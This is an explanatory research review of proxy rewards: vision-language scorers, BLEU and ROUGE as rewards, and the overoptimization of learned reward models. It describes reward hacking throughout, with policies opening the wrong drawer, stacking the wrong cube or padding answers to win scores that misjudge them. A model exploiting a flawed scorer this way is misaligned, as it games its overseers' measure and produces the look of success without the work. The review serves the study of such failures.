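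The researchers fine-tuned the vision-language models on expert play, then altered pairs of behaviour and instruction so that they no longer matched. They reversed the frames, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two steps, or removed one step. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores, even though training had included similar pairs as negative examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

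Agents did worse with these rewards than with no extra reward. In Minigrid, agents trained on two versions of the cosine reward scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for agents trained only on the game's reward. Agents with a bonus for exploring new situations scored 55.5. In Crafter, 98% of the models' rewards on test pairs were correct, but agents still scored about 10, compared with 16.8 without the cosine reward. They scored lower partly because the fixed walkthrough didn't cover events such as zombie attacks.

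Huang and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of false positives, which are rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, so they replaced the models with simulated rewards based on the game's internal state. The table shows results for three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents also had an exploration bonus. A higher learning score means the agent collected more reward during training.

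| Instruction reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards for getting near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Giving no instruction reward is equivalent to missing every success, the extreme case of false negatives, but it did much less harm than either kind of false positive. When instructions could be completed in any order, the agent kept walking to the final door without first collecting the key. Completing all the instructions in order would still have earned the most reward, but most agents didn't get that far.

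Even with perfect rewards, agents that followed the instructions without the exploration bonus learned more slowly than agents that only explored. The explorers had found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope, while the walkthrough led the other agents down a ladder and across a conveyor belt.

### Why false positives do more harm

Suppose a new policy completes a task in 1 of 100 attempts and comes close in 10. If a scorer misses half of the successes but makes no other mistakes, successes receive an average reward of 0.5 and near misses receive none. Training still makes successes more common, though more slowly than with a perfect scorer.

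Now suppose the scorer recognizes every success but also rewards half of the near misses. It gives five false rewards for every true one, so most of the early reinforcement goes to near misses. The average reward over all attempts is 0.06, while near misses average 0.5, so training makes near misses more common too. Successes earn more, so the policy could eventually learn the task, but if it settles on near misses first, it may stop producing the rare successes it needs to improve.

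In a related argument, Huang and colleagues argue that overestimating the value of a situation breaks the condition for a mathematical bound on one source of error in the final policy, while underestimating it preserves the bound. The policy may then move toward overestimated situations, which increases the error. This does not prove that false positives are always worse than false negatives, since a policy learns nothing from a scorer that never gives a reward.

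The proposed remedy gives a single reward when the similarity passes a high threshold, and lowers that reward for instructions the model detects too often. In Minigrid, this raised the score of one version from 12.4 to 37.5. But in Crafter it lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0, because survival requires repeating actions such as drinking.

Baumli and colleagues had also used a threshold and stopped after one reward, and their goals were short enough to check in a single image. These differences may explain why their agents did better, but the two studies also used different games and models, and neither tested the other's setup.

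### Correcting a verdict with demonstrations

Newer vision-language models can judge directly from video whether a robot succeeded, but they sometimes count failures as successes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if its vision-language model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. In a check on 40 hand-labelled attempts, this threshold produced substantially fewer false positives than asking the model for a yes or no.

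Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg, using verdicts from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B as the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

Their method, Demo2Reward, uses demonstrations to rewrite the instruction that the scoring model receives:

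1. Collect a few demonstrations (three per task in simulation) and label each frame according to whether the task is complete.
2. Cut each demonstration off after every frame, so that a demonstration of 50 frames becomes 50 clips. Most show an unfinished task.
3. Show a second vision-language model a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and some misjudged clips, and ask for a better instruction.
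4. Keep the new instruction if it improves the score below, and repeat for 100 steps.
5. Run the search ten times, choose the best instruction, and leave it unchanged while the policy trains.

The score for an instruction is

share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

The weight of 0.01 makes avoiding false positives the main goal, so an instruction that always leads to a verdict of failure scores well despite being useless. For the task of putting a can in a container, such an instruction would have scored 1, compared with 0.749 for the original instruction and 1.007 for the final one. The search can get stuck on these useless instructions, so the researchers ran it several times.

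| Task | False positives, before and after | Successes recognized, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Square nut onto peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Round nut onto peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

These rates were measured on the demonstrations used to choose the instructions, so they may be optimistic. How well the policies learned is a better test. In Meta-World, the corrected instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to training on the true reward. Policies also improved on the square-nut task, although the new instruction missed 93% of the finished clips. This fits the argument that false negatives do less harm, but the policies also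 learned directly from the demonstrations, so they depended less on the verdicts.

Most corrections defined success more specifically. The new version of "Cover the pot with the lid" also required that the gripper had let go of the lid. Other corrections reflected quirks of the videos or the model. One described a blue stick as red, and another required a closed box to be lifted off the table, which was not part of the task. The prompt had become a small learned reward model, fitted to a few examples and liable to pick up accidental features.

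Distance to a demonstration gives a policy partial credit for getting closer, but penalizes other ways of covering the pot. A verdict gives credit for any method, but only once the lid is on. Because the verdict can't exceed 1, a policy can't keep raising the score of a single attempt, though it can still increase the share of attempts that falsely receive a 1.

In the Meta-World experiments, agents trained on *RoboCLIP*'s reward, which measures similarity to a demonstration video, did not achieve meaningful success, while agents trained on the corrected verdicts did. The learning algorithm was designed for rewards of 0 or 1, so the researchers had to rescale the similarity scores, which may have put *RoboCLIP* at a disadvantage. Showing the scoring model the demonstration alongside each attempt, without changing the instruction, worked worse than showing it no demonstration.

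### Opening the wrong drawer

A rising success rate can also hide false positives. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was the probability of success according to Robometer, a vision-language model trained to score robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on whether the robot actually opened the middle drawer raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

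Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time. It had seemed accurate because, on the starting policy's attempts, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures achieved little and were easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β:

π(rollout) ∝ π₀(rollout) × exp(r(rollout)/β)

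Here π₀ is the starting policy. When optimization is weak, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all rollouts. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, both far above the overall average of 0.32, so both became more common, as successes and near misses did in the earlier example.

Stronger optimization can reverse the gains. One run used a simpler setup in which the policy only chose among 24 fixed sources of random noise for the robot's movements. Training on Robometer's reward reduced successes from 12 to 4 of 64 attempts and increased wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54.

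The same setup also tested LIV, a model that scores the final image by its cosine similarity to the instruction. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a blue cube nearby. In one run, training on this score raised the average cosine from −0.170 to −0.163, but successes fell from 20 to 6 out of 64, and the robot stacked the blue cube 46 times. Training on the true result raised successes to 63 but lowered the average cosine to −0.178, below that of the untrained policy.

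The drawer problem also appeared on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the true result. Luo and colleagues propose labeling and scoring the starting policy's attempts before training to check whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace. This check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their main experiments, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

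They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they reset the positions of any objects the instruction didn't mention, rendered the video again and scored the new version. Opening the upper drawer then earned no credit, and the wrong-drawer rate on the real robot was 10.8%.

Demo2Reward might not catch errors such as a robot opening the wrong drawer, because its negative examples are unfinished parts of successful demonstrations. A developer would probably have to add failures from the policy's own attempts to correct how it judges such cases.

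## Word overlap with reference texts against reward models

Many text tasks come with a complete example answer, such as a human translation or summary, and the simplest way to measure similarity to it is to count shared words. Researchers developed BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries, and both were later used as rewards.

Two experiments compared word-overlap scores with reward models and got different results. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that selecting summaries by ROUGE worked much worse than selecting them with a reward model. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with BLEU as the reward, and these did almost as well as models trained with a reward model.

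### How ROUGE and BLEU work

In its recall form, ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output. *ModeX* (2026) describes the variants ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's wording that also appears in the reference. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) then amounts to

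BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference. An n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a common word doesn't raise pₙ. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

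Suppose the reference is "the museum opens at nine and closes at five". An output that changes "nine" to "ten" matches 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 two-word sequences, 4 of 7 three-word sequences and 2 of 6 four-word sequences. It is as long as the reference, so its BLEU is (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) = 0.60.

| Output | ROUGE-1 recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the museum opens at ten and closes at five | 0.89 | 0.60 |
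| the museum opens at nine | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Copy of the reference plus nine unrelated words | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| visitors can enter from nine until five | 0.22 | 0 |

Both scores are far higher for the answer with the wrong opening time than for the correct paraphrase. ROUGE recall also doesn't penalize padding, while BLEU does. BLEU accepts several references and counts an n-gram as a match if any of them contains it, so adding the paraphrase as a second reference would raise the paraphrase's score from 0 to 1.

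*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers began using word-overlap scores for reinforcement learning in translation, captioning and summarization. Their models learned to predict the next word, but evaluations used BLEU or ROUGE, so it seemed natural to optimize those scores directly. Some policies then produced text that scored well but was not fluent. Researchers responded by mixing the reward with the usual SFT loss, adding hand-written rewards, or switching to scores that compare meaning.

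### Selecting Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models by using each to pick the best of N summaries of each Reddit post, with N as high as 2,048. The summaries came from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. ROUGE had an advantage because it used the post's reference summary and the reward models did not, but summary quality still peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models, including an earlier version trained on about a quarter less data.

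The researchers also measured how often each score agreed with a labeller's choice between two summaries from the same model.

| Model that wrote the summaries | Two labellers | Reward model (6.7B) | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B, supervised | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B, trained on a reward model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

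ROUGE's agreement with the labellers fell from about 57% to 50%, which is chance level. The reward model's agreement also fell, from about 70% to 62%, but the labellers agreed less with each other too, which suggests that the better summaries were harder to compare. Log probability under the 6.7B supervised model, the measure of similarity that SFT uses, fell from 54% to 47%. Similarity to a reference may help separate poor summaries from adequate ones but not adequate ones from good ones.

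The reward models had faults too. When Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning against an early version and weakened the KL penalty, the summaries improved at first but then got worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with labellers' preferences. The most heavily optimized summaries were long, odd and of low quality, though they still gave the gist of the post.

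The researchers found another error in the 1.3B reward model by adding "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The model scored the altered summary higher about two-thirds of the time. So neither ROUGE nor the reward model was safe to optimize indefinitely, but ROUGE failed earlier.

### Training chat models on BLEU

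Before training anything, Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. With references from five other language models, BLEU matched the user's choice in 74.2% of pairs. For a reward model with 27 billion parameters, the paper reports 75.6% in its introduction but 77.6% in its detailed results, which also give 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion. BLEU was therefore 1.4 to 3.4 points behind the reward models. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user's choice in 65.1% of pairs.

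ROUGE-L agreed with users about as often as BLEU did, so the contrast with 2020 doesn't come from the choice of overlap score. The difference in answer pairs probably explains part of it. Chatbot Arena compares different models, and Chang and colleagues excluded ties, so the better answer was often easier to identify than in Stiennon and colleagues' pairs. During reinforcement learning, however, a reward has to rank answers from the same policy, which is harder.

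For training, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the advantages. Because GRPO uses only the differences within a group, a model can still learn when BLEU is close to zero, as it often is even for good answers to open-ended questions. However, GRPO also magnifies small, meaningless differences.

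Chang and colleagues drew a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly related to writing, from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses. They selected the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU. The existing responses served as references, and people had written 45% of those in the pool. For comparison, they trained other models on the same prompts with the 8B reward model, with random rewards, or by SFT on the references. The table gives the average score on four chat benchmarks, with another language model as the judge.

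| Starting model | Before training | Random reward | SFT, one pass | SFT, as many steps as GRPO | BLEU | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | – | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The reward model was slightly better for both Qwen models, and BLEU was slightly better for Llama, which had already undergone SFT on the whole pool. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gap came entirely from MT-Bench, where BLEU scored 70.8 and the reward model 76.8. On the other three benchmarks, the two were within 0.6 points of each other.

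With the same number of training steps, SFT on the references beat training with BLEU as the reward on both Qwen models and equalled it on Llama. BLEU therefore provided a useful signal from the references, but optimising for it added little to what imitation could learn from them.

Chang and colleagues also had two of the paper's co-authors compare 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models without knowing which model wrote each answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in the remaining 47.5%. The annotators' agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

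The BLEU-trained model did better on factual accuracy as measured by VeriScore, an automatic method that extracts claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. The score depends on the share of claims that the results support and on whether the answer makes enough supported claims.

| Questions | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
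| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The share of supported claims was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for BLEU than for the reward model on all three sets. Names, dates and figures are often the same in any correct answer, so overlap may reward them more reliably than it rewards style. But VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question, and it makes mistakes. In one answer from a BLEU-trained model, it rejected the claim that Kane Tanaka, a Japanese woman born in 1903, was alive in October 2023, but accepted the claim that *Guinness World Records* recognized her as the oldest living person at that time.

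BLEU's clearest weakness was mathematics. In a larger check on 18,219 pairs with a single reference each, it agreed poorly with people on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look different. For example, the answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equally correct but share no words, though a verifiable reward can treat them as equal.

Some changes did not come from the references. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-3B began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", which occurred in fewer than 1% of the references. The reward-model version began 71% with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified habits already latent in Qwen. The policy could not have learned to open with "Certainly!" from BLEU's reward for similarity to the references, but one extra word in a long answer barely lowers the score.

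### Reference quality and length

Several differences between the two experiments could explain their results. The evidence is strongest for the references and the selection of prompts.

In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3B policy trained on a reward model to the Reddit reference summaries in 61% of comparisons. They gave a perfect score of 7 out of 7 to 23% of the references and 45% of the 6.7B policy's summaries. ROUGE measures word overlap with the references, so a policy that maximised it would at best reproduce these weaker summaries.

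Reference summaries of news articles can be bad. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, which came from the "highlights" on the news site. The researchers examined 20 of the cases with the largest gaps. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because the headline had already given it, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

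Chang and colleagues varied the references. On Chatbot Arena, a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement with users, while one from the small Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts with different references.

| Reward | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| BLEU, Tulu 3 references | 45.3 |
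| BLEU, five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| BLEU, o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| BLEU, DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| Reward model | 44.1 |

Stronger models didn't always write more useful references. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest on Chatbot Arena among the models that wrote references, but training on its references barely improved on the untrained model's score of 34.3. References from the much weaker Llama model were almost as useful as Claude's.

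Length is a likely reason. In the agreement test, Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. The greater the difference in length, the less often BLEU scores matched people's judgments (a correlation of −0.78). During training, the policy could write at most 512 tokens, while Gemini's references averaged 670. BLEU's brevity penalty would then have lowered the scores of many answers however good they were, and longer answers would have scored higher simply for being longer.

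Using more references raised agreement with people but didn't always improve training. Training with five references per prompt worked better than with any single synthetic reference, but not better than with the Tulu 3 reference alone. The suitability of the references seems to matter more than their number.

Another comparison suggests what happens when references are weak and the policy is already good. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. Their references included casual Reddit answers and the output of an older language model. They trained separate policies on ROUGE-L, on a 3B reward model and by SFT. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers used the same scale to rate answers to a sample of 150 prompts,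 with the model names hidden.

| Policy | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Imitating the references made the model much worse, which strongly suggests that the references were poor. Training with ROUGE-L neither helped nor hurt much, and the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. The policy trained with the reward model learned to write longer answers, which reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60. GPT-4 rated this policy highest, but people rated it below every other policy except SFT.

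This reversal is a reason for caution about the benchmarks in *BLEUBERI*, which also rely on a language model's judgement. But the same length exploit probably didn't affect that comparison much. On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained with the reward model wrote shorter answers than the BLEU-trained one, averaging 554 tokens against 686. Training also capped answers at 512 tokens, a lower limit that left less room for padding.

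### Hard prompts and stronger starting models

The results of training with BLEU depended heavily on which prompts were used. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000 prompts, ranking their difficulty by the BLEU score of the untrained model's answers. The average benchmark score was 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones, 38.8 with medium ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which was slightly below the score before training.

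A low BLEU score probably often meant that the untrained model had missed the task. When asked for headlines about renewable bio-energy, it wrote about counting fruit with Python. Any answer about bio-energy would share more words with the reference, so BLEU was a useful signal. On an easy prompt, where all eight answers are relevant, differences in BLEU may mostly reflect the choice of synonyms. This would also explain why ROUGE's agreement falls on better summaries.

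BLEU did clearly worse in an independent experiment without this selection. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO on 10,000 randomly sampled prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. The table shows averages over five benchmarks for open-ended tasks.

| Starting model | Before training | Random reward | SFT | BLEU | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
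| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 11.0 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 12.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 37.3 |

Training with BLEU still improved both models greatly, but they scored 5 to 6 points lower than with the reward model and 3 to 5 lower than with SFT. Besides different prompts, Jiang and colleagues used a newer reward model, other references and other benchmarks. But the direction matches Chang and colleagues' own test, in which random prompts lowered the BLEU-trained model's score by almost 5 points.

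It is less clear whether training with a reward model also requires hard prompts. Chang and colleagues repeated the training with the reward model on the 5,000 prompts it scored lowest, and the 7B average only fell from 45.9 to 45.8. They conclude that hard prompts matter less for a reward model. However, both sets of prompts were hard by some measure, and the paper doesn't report training with the reward model on random prompts.

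A stronger starting model could explain why reinforcement learning on BLEU no longer produces broken text. Chang and colleagues credit better base models for part of their success, and they gave Llama-3.1-8B extra SFT because the model was too weak without it. A good starting model seems to help training with either reward, but the evidence doesn't show that it closes the gap between BLEU and a reward model. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B than for Qwen2.5-3B in *BLEUBERI*, but slightly larger for the 7B model in Jiang and colleagues' results.

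### Amount of optimization and the strength of the comparison

Stiennon and colleagues increased optimization until quality fell, whereas Chang and colleagues made one pass over 5,000 prompts and didn't look for the point at which BLEU would fail. Chang and colleagues' results show that limited training on BLEU can work, which is consistent with the early peak that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE in 2020.

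BLEU and the reward model may respond differently to more training data. When the training set for Qwen2.5-7B grew from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts, the average score with BLEU fell from 45.3 to 44.6, while the average with the reward model rose from 44.1 to 45.9. These changes are small, and the added prompts were also easier, so the drop doesn't establish that BLEU's performance had peaked.

Research on speech models gives a clearer sign that overlap scores can come to differ when a model is optimized for one of them. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a 2B model to answer questions about recordings. Training on BLEU raised BLEU from 27.7 to 44.9, compared with 40.9 for SFT. Training on ROUGE-L gave a slightly higher ROUGE-L than training on BLEU (65.4 against 64.9), but its BLEU was only 38.0, below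 that of SFT. Part of the gain on each score was therefore specific to that score. Without human evaluation, it is unclear which gains made the answers better. Training also diverged when the researchers removed the KL penalty.

The close result in *BLEUBERI* may also be partly due to a weak reward-model run, especially on Llama. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used GRPO with an 8B reward model from the same Skywork family. They started from a Llama-3.1-8B that had also been through SFT and, without any added reasoning, raised its score on WildBench, one of the four benchmarks in *BLEUBERI*, from −10.6 to 33.2. That is equivalent to a rise from 44.7 to 66.6 on the 0-to-100 scale that Chang and colleagues use. In *BLEUBERI*, training with the reward model raised Llama's score only from 54.9 to 57.8. The two experiments used different prompts and SFT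 data, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, Chang and colleagues say they did little tuning of each method, and training with a reward model can evidently improve this starting model much more than it did in their comparison.

### Combining references with learned scores

BLEU and a reward model make partly different errors. Chang and colleagues converted both scores to z-scores and averaged them. With a single reference from Claude, this average agreed with Chatbot Arena users more often than either score alone.

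Better agreement did not lead to better training. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, the combined reward gave an average of 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU and 44.1 for the reward model. The differences are small enough that the order could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected gain.

Another way to combine them is to learn the similarity measure. Li and colleagues trained PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters, on 19,000 examples of an answer, a reference and a quality rating from 1 to 5. It predicts the rating from the two texts, and the prediction serves as the reward. In the comparison with ROUGE-L, people rated 51% of answers from the policy trained with PrefBERT at least 4, compared with 42% for ROUGE-L, 38% for the starting model and 32% for the reward model. That policy's answers averaged 258 words, so PrefBERT avoided most of the reward model's length problem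 while using the same weak references for training.

Jiang and colleagues kept an explicit comparison but counted only the words that matter. Their reward works as follows:

1. A language model lists the key points that an answer to the prompt must cover.
2. For each point, it extracts keywords or short phrases from the reference. Together they make up about 15% of the text.
3. A program finds these keywords in the policy's answer and computes the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both texts. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of keywords found in the reference or the answer, whichever is larger.
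4. The content reward is the average over all key points.
5. Short programs written by the language model check features of style such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of content and style.

In the museum example, the keywords could be "nine" and "five". The paraphrase about visitors would get a content score of 1, and the answer with the wrong opening time would get 0.5. Repeating both keywords would double the number found in the answer and lower the score to 0.5, so keyword stuffing doesn't help.

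This reward reached an average of 31.1 on Qwen2.5-3B and 39.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, ahead of both BLEU and the reward model. Using three references per prompt contributed to the result, but the improvement over BLEU suggests that plain word overlap had left much of the information in the references unused. The comparison still doesn't account for how an answer uses the keywords, so "The museum is closed from nine until five" would get the full content score.

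## How far a learned reward model can be optimized before quality falls

Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with a reward model, but they optimized too little to show where either score stops being useful. Finding that point requires measuring true quality at every stage of optimization, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

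### A gold model and its proxies

The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

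One prompt in these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With best-of-30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, so these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from its gold model but don't measure any gap between the gold model and human judgment.

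### The two curves

Scores for a single prompt jump about, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found

best-of-N: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak gain is 0.625, at N of about 12. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

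Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak gold score. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, and training on the same comparisons four times did not. A 6B policy started out better than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Only two policy sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence about much more capable models.

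In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy's quality still degrades at higher divergences, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

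### Why optimization selects for errors

A proxy score is the gold score plus an error, so an output can score well because it is good or because the error is large. Suppose the gold score and the error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If an output's proxy score is 4 points above average, its expected gold score is 2 points above average, and the other 2 points are expected to come from error.

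Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty favors overrated outputs in the same way. Overrating an output by one point multiplies its probability by exp(1/λ), up to a factor common to all outputs, where λ is the strength of the penalty in the formula that explained the wrong-drawer failures. The multiplier is 7.4 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the loss of gold reward from this exponential factor.

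In the example with independent errors, quality still rises by half a point for each point of proxy reward. Selection for noise therefore explains why a proxy exaggerates the improvement, but not why quality falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as answers far longer than any in the comparisons.

Another cause is that some kinds of output are easier to misjudge than others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but its errors for the rest have a standard deviation of 2. About one output in 800 then scores above 6 because of an error, while only one in a billion does so because its quality is that high. Almost all the top-scoring outputs are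 therefore mediocre, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats from its start. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

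σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways:

1. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards. A standard inequality for the KL divergence implies that a policy within K nats of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws gives the limit σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

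The table shows the second limit for σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The third column gives the KL budget at which the data become the constraint, and the last column gives the N at which best-of-N reaches it.

| Comparisons (M) | Maximum gain | KL budget (nats) | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.26 | 2.6 | 34 |
| 300,000 | 4.17 | 8.7 | 16,000 |
| 600,000 | 4.33 | 9.4 | 33,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 5.16 | 13.3 | 1,600,000 |

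Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons adds only 0.16 to the maximum gain. A developer should therefore increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one lets the policy optimize differences that cannot be determined from the data.

This bound levels off but never falls. Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that comes within a constant factor of the bound by scoring each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the expected quality. In their model, limited data alone can only stop quality from improving, and a decline requires a reward model that fills the gaps in the data badly.

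The formula makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, so a comparison between answers gives no information about similar answers. But a reward model's purpose is to generalize to new answers. The formula is therefore more useful for showing the shape of the relationship than for estimating the actual maximum.

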